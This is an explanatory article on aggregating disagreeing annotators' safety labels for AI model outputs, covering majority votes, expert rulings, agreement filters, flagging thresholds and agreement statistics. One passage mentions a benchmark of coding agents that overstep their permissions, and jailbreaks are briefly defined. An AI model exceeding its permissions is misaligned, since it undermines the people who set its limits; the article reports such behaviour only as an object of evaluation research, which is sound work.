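# Aggregating Conflicting Safety Labels from Multiple Annotators

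## Why raters disagree about whether an output is safe

To measure how safe an AI model is, developers and outside evaluators collect many of its responses and have people judge whether each one is harmful. Such judgements also serve as training data for models and for the filters that screen their output. Often several people judge the same response, and when they disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their judgements into one label. That decision affects which responses count as harmful and how often a model seems to misbehave, and it can change which of two models looks safer.

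### From one rating to a ranking

Ratings are recorded in a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater. An *item* is what raters label, usually a prompt together with a model's response. A *rater* is a person who labels items, and an item's *panel* is the group of raters who label it. The table below shows ratings for two imaginary models that answered the same four prompts. Each 1 is a *flag*, one rater's judgement that the item is unsafe.

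| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, prompt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Model A, prompt 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model A, prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, prompt 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Model B, prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
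| Model B, prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The votes are fictional, but Model A's answer to prompt 3 can represent a real one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) describes a conversation in which a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replies kindly about the wonders of nature, then changes the subject by asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Some raters accepted the reply and others judged it unsafe.

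In the table, two of the five raters flag the response, so its *vote share* is 0.4. The vote share is an estimate of the response's *flag probability*, the chance that a rater drawn at random from the whole rater population would flag it. With only five votes, the estimate is rough. If the flag probability is 0.4, three or more raters in a new panel of five would flag the response about 32% of the time.

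An *aggregation rule* turns the panel's votes into a label or score. A majority vote gives this response a *hard label*, the single category "safe". A *soft label* would keep the proportions, 0.4 unsafe and 0.6 safe. The *gold label* is the one the dataset's makers treat as correct, and it may come from a vote, an expert or a discussion. The *harm rate* is the share of a model's outputs that count as unsafe under a stated rule. By majority vote, both models have a harm rate of 25%. If one more rater had flagged the flat-Earth answer, Model A's harm rate would be 50%, and it would rank below Model B.

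Real comparisons use far more items, but their margins can also be thin. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and labelled the responses with an automated judge (another model). Harm rates ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 8B had the second-lowest rate at 1.7%, a difference from Qwen of roughly a dozen responses. Two people also read a sample of 1,050 responses. One flagged 161 and the other 103, so the sample's harm rate is 15.3% or 9.8%, depending on the rater.

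### What can lie behind a split vote

Some disagreement comes from inattention. A tired or distracted rater may press the wrong button or miss a sentence, and would answer differently another day. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, call this within-person error and distinguish it from a rater's stable habits.

Raters also disagree because guidelines are unclear or misread. The flat-Earth conversation comes from DICES, a public dataset in which 123 raters judged each of 350 chatbot conversations and were asked to judge only the chatbot's response. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's labels and found that some raters had misunderstood the task and flagged conversations because the *user* had said something harmful, even where the chatbot had answered safely. Others flagged responses that changed the subject without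 refusing or correcting the user. Here the guidelines were at fault because they did not specify whether deflection is good enough.

Raters also disagree when an item can be read in more than one way. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of AI-generated images, including one made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Twenty-eight raters marked it as violent and four as not harmful. Several said that anyone who had not seen the prompt would mistake the paint for blood.

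Finally, raters differ in values and experience. Millennial raters tended to find the Mount Everest reply unsafe, while older raters were less likely to. For one image whose prompt involved a slur against Black people, Wang and colleagues report that every non-Black rater called it unsafe and every Black rater called it safe. Expertise does not remove such differences. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, because they judged from different normative frameworks.

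These causes overlap, especially unclear guidelines and differing values. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying a vague safety rule usually requires choosing whose understanding of harm to use.

### Telling the causes apart

A vote of two to three does not show whether raters hold different fixed views or are each unsure. Suppose that 40% of raters would always flag an item and 60% never would, or that every rater is unsure and flags it 40% of the time. In both cases, a random panel of five produces exactly two flags with probability 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.35, and the probabilities of all other counts match too. Adding raters does not help distinguish the cases, because the share of flags approaches 40% in both. Asking the same raters again does help, because raters with fixed views always repeat their answer, while unsure raters repeat it only 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time.

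Raters often change their answers when they label the same text again. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again at least two weeks later. Pairs of raters agreed with each other 64.2% of the time, and raters agreed with their own earlier answers only 74.5% of the time. The least consistent rater matched their earlier answers only 20% of the time. A later study, *Consistency is Key* (2025), found that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. For offensive language, raters agreed with each other 68.3% of the time and with themselves 74.4% of the time.

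Those two percentages give a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from stable differences of view. If raters had no such differences, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. The gap between the two figures therefore measures stable differences, provided a rater's second answer does not depend on memory of the first. On offensive language, raters differed from each other 31.7% of the time and from themselves 25.6%, so only about a fifth of the disagreement looks stable. For the hate-speech texts, the same calculation gives nearly three tenths. These fractions should not be generalized to all safety data, because the samples of crowdworkers were small and earlier raters had already disagreed about the offensive-language items. Still, they are a reason not to treat every split vote as a disagreement about values.

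Repeat ratings also don't show whether a rater changed their answer out of carelessness or because the item is hard. *Consistency is Key* proposed that items on which raters disagree with each other but not with themselves should be subjective, while items on which they disagree both with each other and with themselves should be ambiguous or badly labelled. When two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not match the agreement figures. The two also had trouble agreeing on how to sort the items.

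Rater identifiers can also show whether one rater is stricter than another. Mishra and colleagues' totals imply that their two human raters disagreed on 78 of the 1,050 responses. The first rater alone flagged 68 of these, and the second alone flagged 10. Random slips would have split more evenly, so the second rater evidently had a higher bar for calling something harmful, though the counts don't show whether that came from personal values or from a reading of the guidelines. Without identifiers, these disagreements would appear only as 78 ties. Identifiers are most useful when each person labels many items, since raters are not uniformly strict or lenient. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation comes from how individuals react to particular items, more than from rater characteristics or the items alone.

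The remaining option is to ask for reasons. Wang and colleagues did so on a large scale, with 637 raters, 1,000 pairs of prompt and image, and a free-text box that drew 5,372 comments. The comments reveal things that no vote count could:

- Some raters judged the prompt, although the instructions put the image first. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."
- Some took a rendering fault, such as a distorted face, as a sign of pain or menace.
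- Nudity seemed to crowd out other concerns, such as stereotyping, in the same picture.

Ratings also depended on whether the question was about harm to the rater or harm to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, and Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23.

Comments are a biased sample of raters' reasons, because a third of these raters wrote none and 90 wrote more than twenty each. People are also poor at explaining their own decisions, and a stated reason may be a rationalisation, so Oesterling and colleagues preferred to infer each rater's rules from the labels.

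### Applying a policy or giving an opinion

Wang and colleagues also conclude that guidelines influence which images raters flag. Their evidence is indirect, since the study did not compare different sets of guidelines. It consists mainly of raters' reasoning that went beyond their instructions.

In an earlier experiment that did vary the guidelines, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*) randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the criteria question with only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9% in the opinion group, 93.7% in the group with full guidelines and 72.5% in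 the control group. The control and opinion groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. It seems that people who are told to apply a standard fall back on their own views when the standard isn't explained in enough detail.

Röttger and colleagues call the opinion-seeking approach *descriptive* and the policy-applying approach *prescriptive*. Whether a dissenting vote is an error depends on which approach was used. If a written policy allows a chatbot to change the subject, the two raters who flagged the flat-Earth answer misapplied it, and the remedy is training or correction. If the policy doesn't cover the case, their votes reveal a gap for its writers to fill. If the raters were asked for their own opinions, their flags are data about what people think, and a majority vote discards some of that data. A rater giving an opinion can still make a mistake,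 but only by choosing a label that doesn't match their own considered view, whatever the majority chose. Many datasets don't specify either approach, which Röttger and colleagues regard as the worst option because the labels neither measure opinion properly nor follow one policy consistently.

The choice of which label counts as correct can change whether disagreement appears to come from difficult items or from differences between raters. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and two months later reviewed their own and each other's labels and reasons. When the consensus label counted as correct, errors varied more from item to item than from rater to rater (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in their model). When each rater's own later verdict counted as correct, nearly all the variation was between raters (1.19, against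 0.05 for items). Four raters are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, and the task did not involve safety.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two raters. It overstates agreement when one label dominates, because two people who call almost everything safe will often match by chance. The opinion group above had 73.9% raw agreement but scored 0.20 on a statistic that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The group with full guidelines scored 0.78.

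For two raters the usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P_o is the raw agreement and P_e the agreement to expect if each rater had handed out the same number of flags at random. The two human raters of Mishra and colleagues both flagged 93 responses, split on 78 and both passed 879, so P_o = 972/1,050 = 0.926. The first flagged 15.3% of responses and the second 9.8%, so by chance they would both flag 0.153 × 0.098 = 1.5% and both pass 0.847 × 0.902 = 76.4%. That makes P_e about 0.779, and kappa (0.926 − 0.779)/(1 − 0.779), or about 0.66.

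Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement and D_e is the rate expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which makes it more versatile than kappa-type measures, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes. For two raters and complete data, alpha and kappa are close but not equivalent, although James describes them as equivalent. Alpha estimates chance from both raters' pooled flags, while kappa uses each rater's own rate. Here alpha is 0.662 and kappa is 0.664.

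Both statistics give odd results when unsafe items are rare, as they usually are in safety testing. In each row below, two raters label 1,000 items, disagree on 20, and flag the same number as unsafe.

| Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 20 | 490 | 98% | 50.0% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 20 | 975 | 98% | 97.0% | 0.32 |
| 0 | 20 | 980 | 98% | 98.0% | −0.01 |

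Kappa values like the one in the bottom row occur in practice. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compares automated judges with human raters. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on violations that involve reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types of violation that almost never occurred. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes such scores to the "prevalence paradox", which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. When one label dominates, chance agreement approaches 1, and a few disagreements can reduce kappa to about zero. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentages alongside kappa and alpha. Some researchers add a prevalence-adjusted kappa, but for two labels this equals 2P_o − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale.

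A low kappa can still reflect real disagreement rather than an artefact, because kappa depends on whether the raters flag the same items, which raw agreement hides. In the middle row of the table, both raters flagged only 5 of the 25 items that either of them flagged. In the bottom row, both would report a harm rate of 1% without having flagged any of the same outputs. With so few flags, however, kappa is unstable, and one more shared flag would change it noticeably.

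## Majority voting, expert rulings and dropping disputed items

Calculating a harm rate requires one label per item, even when raters disagree. Dataset makers usually take the majority vote, let an expert decide, or drop the disputed items.

### Majority voting

A majority vote gives an item the label that more than half of its panel chose. The best-known argument for it is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions:

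- One of the two answers is correct, whatever the voters decide.
- Voters are right or wrong independently of one another.
- Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.

For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises with n and approaches 1. Take three raters who are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Voting has cut the error rate roughly in half. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the theorem works in reverse: a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of five 31.7%.

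Independence requires more than keeping raters from talking to each other, because people who never speak can still make the same mistake. The encyclopedia entry lists shared evidence, shared concepts and the heat of the room as common causes of error. Raters on a safety project also share guidelines and an interface. If a chatbot presents a dangerous chemical recipe as cleaning advice, most lay raters will probably label it safe for the same reason.

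To see how this affects the gain from voting, suppose that four items in five are easy and each rater gets them right 95% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each rater gets them right only 20% of the time. The average rater is still right 80% of the time, as before.

| Raters in the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one item in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
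| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 80.7% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

When some items are misleading, using three raters improves accuracy by 1.5 percentage points instead of 9.6. Adding more raters then lowers accuracy, because a larger panel is more likely to get the misleading items wrong.

In *The Premises of Condorcet’s Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that this difficulty is general. On a single fixed item, it is reasonable to treat the raters' errors as independent, since everything that influences all of them is fixed too. But nobody can know that the raters are more likely to be right than wrong on that item without knowing whether it is misleading, which may be harder than finding the correct label. Over a random mix of items, raters are plausibly right more often than not, but their errors are correlated.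 Majority labels may still usually be right, but having three raters with 80% accuracy doesn't guarantee labels with 90% accuracy.

Some real ratings show a similar shortfall. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for safety filters in 13 language settings and had ten people judge each of 260 sampled responses. Individual raters matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and majorities matched it 82.7% of the time. If the ten raters had been independent and each 72.6% accurate on every item, as the theorem assumes, their majority would have matched about 89% of the time. Some of the gap may come from errors in the dataset's labels, which language models supplied.

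The theorem's first condition fails when annotators disagree because their values differ. Suppose that 60% of people find a joke degrading and 40% don't, and that nobody has misread it. A majority of a random panel of five will flag the joke 68% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 101 will flag it about 98% of the time. The larger panel makes the label more repeatable, which is easy to mistake for accuracy, but the label only shows which view is more common.

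The majority label also depends on who is on the panel. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from the DICES dataset in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the Black raters, 71% called this unsafe, as did 70% of Latine, 59% of Asian and 44% of White raters. At those rates, a majority vote would label the conversation unsafe 80% of the time with three Black raters and 41% of the time with three White raters.

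Majority voting discards the vote share, even when the majority is right. Votes of two to one and three to none give the same label, and a concern that only a minority ever raises never appears in the harm rate. Across the DICES conversations, individual raters answered "unsafe" 33.1% of the time, but the majority called only 24% of the conversations unsafe. A lower vote threshold would count more of the minority's flags.

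### Expert rulings

An expert ruling replaces the vote with the judgement of someone who has relevant training or authority. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. It describes a side project in which psychiatric experts labelled responses about suicide and self-harm, because the average rater may overlook unacceptable ones. For questions of company policy, the people who write the policy also have an obvious advantage.

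DICES contains both crowd ratings and gold labels from trust-and-safety experts, the staff who write rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so the two can be compared directly. One expert labelled each of the 350 conversations and five others verified it. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the majority view of 104 crowd raters. They had excluded 19 of the original 123 for signs of carelessness, such as working implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same answers.

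| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 119 conversations (34%), and in most of these the experts were stricter. The experts labeled 50% of the chatbot replies harmful, while the crowd's majority labeled 24% of the same replies harmful. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels is 0.32. A similar chance-corrected measure comparing the crowd's individual votes with the expert labels gives 0.20.

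In one disputed conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe for bias, while 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe. In another, the chatbot replied enthusiastically to a user who was excited about Fourth of July fireworks. The experts flagged it for discussing regulated goods, although the rules on fireworks differ between US states.

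The reasons raters selected help explain the gap. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes more than twice as often as the crowd did (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). The crowd more often cited harmful advice and replies in which the chatbot tolerated abuse directed at it. Both groups cited breaches of company policy at similar rates, but often for different conversations (the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political content).

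Agreement also varied by topic, from high for violence and gore to low for sexism, religion and personal insults, although some topics had few conversations. For sexist content, the share of crowd raters who flagged a conversation varied relatively little across conversations, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of a consistent difference between crowd and experts. The crowd's votes varied widely for personal insults, which fits ambiguity better.

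They conclude that the two groups have different kinds of expertise, with experts knowing the institution's policies and crowd raters knowing from experience what hurts people like them. The weak correlation on policy breaches supports the claim about experts. The claim about crowd raters is harder to establish, since the dataset contains nothing about the experts' backgrounds and the study did not interview raters. They propose using expert labels for questions of policy and crowd labels for social norms. That seems sensible where the two can be separated, but the reply about "scrawny" people involves both, so someone would still have to choose which group's label to use.

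Expert rulings can also make a question look more settled than it is. Psychiatrists disagree about therapeutic responses, as the previous section noted, and a dataset with one ruling per item cannot show this disagreement. Having five colleagues verify a ruling helps, but people who check an existing label are probably more likely to agree with it than people who label the item without seeing it.

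Developers then evaluate models against gold labels. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers models that classify text under a written policy, a model counts as accurate on a text only if it exactly matches the "golden set labels" for every policy supplied. Dataset makers also use gold labels to identify bad raters, but in the DICES data, a rater who always sided with the crowd's majority would match the experts only 66% of the time. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* that disagreement with experts should never be the sole reason for removing data.

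A cheaper arrangement sends an item to an expert only if the raters disagree. With three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time, 48% of items would go to the expert, and if the expert is always right, 99.2% of the final labels would be correct. With the mix of straightforward and misleading items above, only 21% would go to the expert and just under 90% of the labels would be correct, because all three raters agree on the wrong answer for about half of the misleading items and those items never reach the expert.

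### Dropping disputed items

Some dataset makers keep only the items on which raters largely agree. It can be reasonable to drop disputed items, because their labels are the least trustworthy and wrong labels in a test set penalise classifiers that are right. Items that split raters because the response was garbled or cut off should be dropped, but filtering by agreement also removes items that are hard to judge.

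Zhao and colleagues used such a filter to build BabelSafe, with five language models in place of human raters. Each model labelled items "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous" under a given safety rule. An item stayed in the dataset only if at least four models labelled it "safe" or at least four labelled it "unsafe".

Suppose five raters label a dataset of 800 clear items, which each rater labels correctly 95% of the time, and 200 borderline items, which each rater flags half the time. A rule that keeps only items on which at least four raters agree would retain about 782 of the clear items but only 75 of the borderline ones. Average agreement between two raters on the same item would rise from 82% to 89%, though nobody had changed an answer. Part of this rise is an artefact of selection. On the surviving borderline items, two raters agree 67% of the time, up from 50%, because the filter kept the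 items on which the raters' random answers happened to match.

Filtering also raises an automated judge's score. If the judge matches the majority label on 95% of clear items and half of the borderline ones, its accuracy is 86% on the full dataset and 91% on the filtered one. Anyone who then used it to label unfiltered outputs would get more errors than the filtered test suggested.

Suppose a model under test produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plainly safe, 20 are plainly unsafe and 80 are borderline, and each rater has a 50% chance of flagging any borderline output. By majority vote of five raters, the expected harm rate is 6%. The filter removes 50 of the borderline outputs, half of which had counted as unsafe, so the rate drops to about 3.7%. If the developer then made all 80 borderline outputs plainly safe, the rate under majority voting would fall from 6% to 2%. The filtered rate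 would understate this improvement, falling only from about 3.7% to 2%.

Dropping disputed items can lower or raise a model's measured harm rate. The rate falls when the dropped items have a larger share of unsafe labels than the dataset as a whole. This is likely for a model that seldom produces harmful output, since even a modest share of unsafe labels among the disputed items would exceed its overall rate. The rate can rise when most of the outputs in the dataset are harmful.

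Disputed items can also be severe. In one DICES conversation with the severity code "extreme", the user accuses immigrant housekeepers of being likely to steal and mocks the way they speak, and the chatbot responds with a remark about translation. Of the crowd raters, 49% called the reply unsafe, 43% called it safe and the rest were unsure, so a consensus filter would remove the conversation. The raters may have split because they judged only the final reply, while the severity code applies to the whole conversation. A safety benchmark should still cover whether a chatbot may let such remarks pass.

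Agreement among language models also doesn't guarantee that people will agree. In BabelSafe's human check, individual raters matched the surviving labels 88.1% of the time on the simplest queries but only 72.6% on responses, which Zhao and colleagues had written to fall near the limits of the rules. Models can make the same mistakes as one another, as raters can, so four matching verdicts are weaker evidence than they would be if the models' errors were independent.

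### How benchmarks and laboratories label by hand

For AILuminate, MLCommons hired two companies to label a sample of prompts and responses. Three raters judged whether each response violated the benchmark's written standard, and a simple majority decided the label. These labels were used to train the ensemble of automated judges that scores the models, so the voting rule affects the published results indirectly. A panel of three cannot tie, but its labels are unstable on disputed items. If each rater has a 40% chance of flagging an item, two separate panels of three would give it opposite labels 46% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues list clearer guidelines, more frequent discussions with raters and more human ratings per response among the improvements they want.

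BabelSafe's panels of ten can tie, and would do so about a quarter of the time on an item that divides people evenly. When Zhao and colleagues compared the majority votes with the dataset's labels, they included 5–5 splits in the total but did not count them as agreement. Resolving ties as "unsafe" would have turned some of these splits into matches and others into disagreements. They used the votes only to check the dataset and did not replace any of its labels.

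Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that nine reviewers labelled an initial 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final judgement, and that a single reviewer labelled each of the rest.

AI laboratories give less detail about human labelling in their system cards, which report a new model's test results. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the share of multi-turn conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic warns against comparing scores between risk areas because each area has its own grading rubric. Internal policy experts also read the transcripts and described how the model's behaviour had changed. Multi-turn conversations about disordered eating have no score, only this expert assessment. The sections on multi-turn tests, child safety and mental health don't give the number of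 experts who read each transcript or a procedure for settling disagreements between them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are allowed under OpenAI's own policies. This is the prescriptive approach, but the sections on safe completions and jailbreaks mention no human panel or voting rule. The test conversations come from difficult cases in which earlier models had not given ideal responses, so the test set favors the kind of cases that a consensus filter tends to remove. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores in earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

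## Flagging thresholds: one rater, a majority or all raters

In a panel of three, a majority vote counts an item as unsafe when at least two raters flag it. Someone more worried about missing harm could require only one flag, and someone more worried about false alarms could require all three. These rules are all *k-of-n thresholds*, which count an item as unsafe when at least k of its n raters flag it. With five raters, k is 1 for the any-rater rule, 3 for a majority and 5 for unanimity, but it can also be 2 or 4.

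### How panel size changes the harm rate

Let p be an item's flag probability. If the panel is a random draw from a large population of raters who vote independently, the chance that the item counts as unsafe is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly j flags. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's theorem, except that p is the chance of a flag rather than a correct answer. The sum reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for the any-rater rule and to pⁿ for unanimity.

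The table applies the formula to an item that 30% of raters would flag.

| Raters in the panel | Any rater | Majority | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 96.0% | 9.9% | 0.002% |

Raters' opinion of the item is the same in every row. The any-rater figure rises because an extra rater can add a flag but can't cancel one, and the unanimity figure falls because an extra rater can break a consensus but can't create one. The expected harm rate is the average of these probabilities over a model's outputs, so it changes in the same way. A developer who went from three raters to five under the any-rater rule would report a higher harm rate for an unchanged model. Harm rates from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even when both evaluators report using the same rule. Majority rates also change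 with panel size, falling for items that fewer than half of raters would flag and rising for items that more than half would flag.

Anyone who has the individual votes can correct for differences in panel size. If two of ten raters flagged an item, a random panel of three drawn from those ten would include at least one who flagged it with probability 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Averaging these probabilities over all items gives the expected any-rater rate for panels of three. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) mentions resampling down to typical panel sizes as one benefit of collecting so many ratings per conversation. Another option is to report the average vote share, which has the same expected value at every panel size.

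### Correlated votes

Across a whole dataset, votes are correlated, because some items are plainly worse than others and one rater's flag makes a second more likely. The usual way to model this is to let the flag probability vary from item to item according to a beta distribution, and to let raters vote independently once it is fixed. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formulas for this beta-binomial model. If p is now the average flag probability and c the correlation between two raters' votes, the distribution's parameters are

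$$\alpha = \frac{p(1-c)}{c}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{c}$$

With p = 0.3 and c = 0.3, α is 0.7 and β about 1.63. The chance that all three raters flag an item is then

$$\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)(\alpha+2)}{(\alpha+\beta)(\alpha+\beta+1)(\alpha+\beta+2)} \approx 9.5\%$$

which is more than three times the figure for independent votes.

| Panel | Any rater | Majority | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
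| 3 raters, independent votes | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 raters, correlation 0.3 | 53.6% | 26.8% | 9.5% |
| 5 raters, independent votes | 83.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| 5 raters, correlation 0.3 | 64.2% | 25.6% | 4.9% |

Correlation moves all three rates towards 30%. If raters always voted alike, every rule would give exactly 30%. Panel size still matters at a correlation of 0.3, but less than before, and the majority rate hardly changes.

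*Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (Leite, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 21,000 tweets labelled by 42 volunteers, with three raters per tweet. At least one rater marked 9,255 tweets as toxic (44.1%), at least two marked 4,424 (21.1%) and all three marked 1,490 (7.1%). Those counts imply that 24.1% of the individual votes were flags. Independent votes at that rate would have given 56.2%, 14.6% and 1.4%. The beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.33 gives 44.2%, 20.8% and 7.2%, a close match, although the correlation comes from the same counts. For five raters, the model predicts that at least one would flag about 54% of tweets, a majority about 20% and all five about 4%.

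Votes can also be correlated because raters share a mistake, as with the misleading items in the previous section. Such votes overstate the evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models used as judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones.

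Shared mistakes also distort the estimated harm rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes simulations in which the true share of positive items was known. At a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty interval around the majority-vote estimate contained the true share only 40% of the time. A beta-binomial model's interval contained it 75% of the time, but the model's accuracy also declined at higher correlations.

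### A thousand responses under three rules

The same comparison is possible for AI model outputs. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. To check their automated judge, five of the researchers read 1,000 responses from ten models, and three people labelled each response as safe, unsafe or uncertain.

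| Votes | Responses |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 726 |
| Two safe, one unsafe | 87 |
| Two unsafe, one safe | 64 |
| One safe, one unsafe, one uncertain | 27 |
| Two alike, with at least one "uncertain" vote | 96 |

Moving from a majority to the any-rater rule adds the 87 responses with one "unsafe" vote and two "safe" votes (8.7 percentage points) and the 27 three-way splits, which each include one "unsafe" vote. The total increase is therefore at least 11.4 points. Moving from a majority to unanimity removes at least the 64 responses with two "unsafe" votes and one "safe" vote, or 6.4 points.

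Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues do not report a harm rate from these votes, but the totals limit its possible range. Of the 3,000 votes, 1,044 were "unsafe" (34.8%) and 141 "uncertain" (4.7%). If "uncertain" counts as no flag, the any-rater rate must be between 44.6% and 48.3%, the majority rate between 32.6% and 36.3%, and the unanimous rate between 20.4% and 26.7%. The published dataset includes all three labels for every response, so anyone can calculate the exact rates. The rates are high partly because nearly all the prompts were jailbreaks.

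The choice of threshold matters much less when raters seldom disagree. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a set of 100 prompts about severe risks, three trained raters applied written guidelines to 3,000 responses and agreed unanimously on 2,750. With only two possible labels, the any-rater flagging rate exceeds the all-rater rate by exactly the share of items with a split vote. The gap is 8.3 points here, compared with 37 points for the Brazilian tweets. The guidelines probably explain some of the difference, but many responses to such blunt prompts may also have been easy to judge.

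### Deriving a threshold from the costs of errors

Decision theory offers a way to choose a threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let q be the probability that an item is harmful, given the evidence. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless item (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of passing a harmful one (a false negative). Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − q)c_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

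$$q\,c_{FN} > (1-q)\,c_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. It drops to 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general derivation, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the simplified version used here. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

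Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. In the formula, c_FN is how much worse it is to pass a harmful item than to flag it. If every flag leads to an hour of review, that hour raises c_FP and lowers c_FN.

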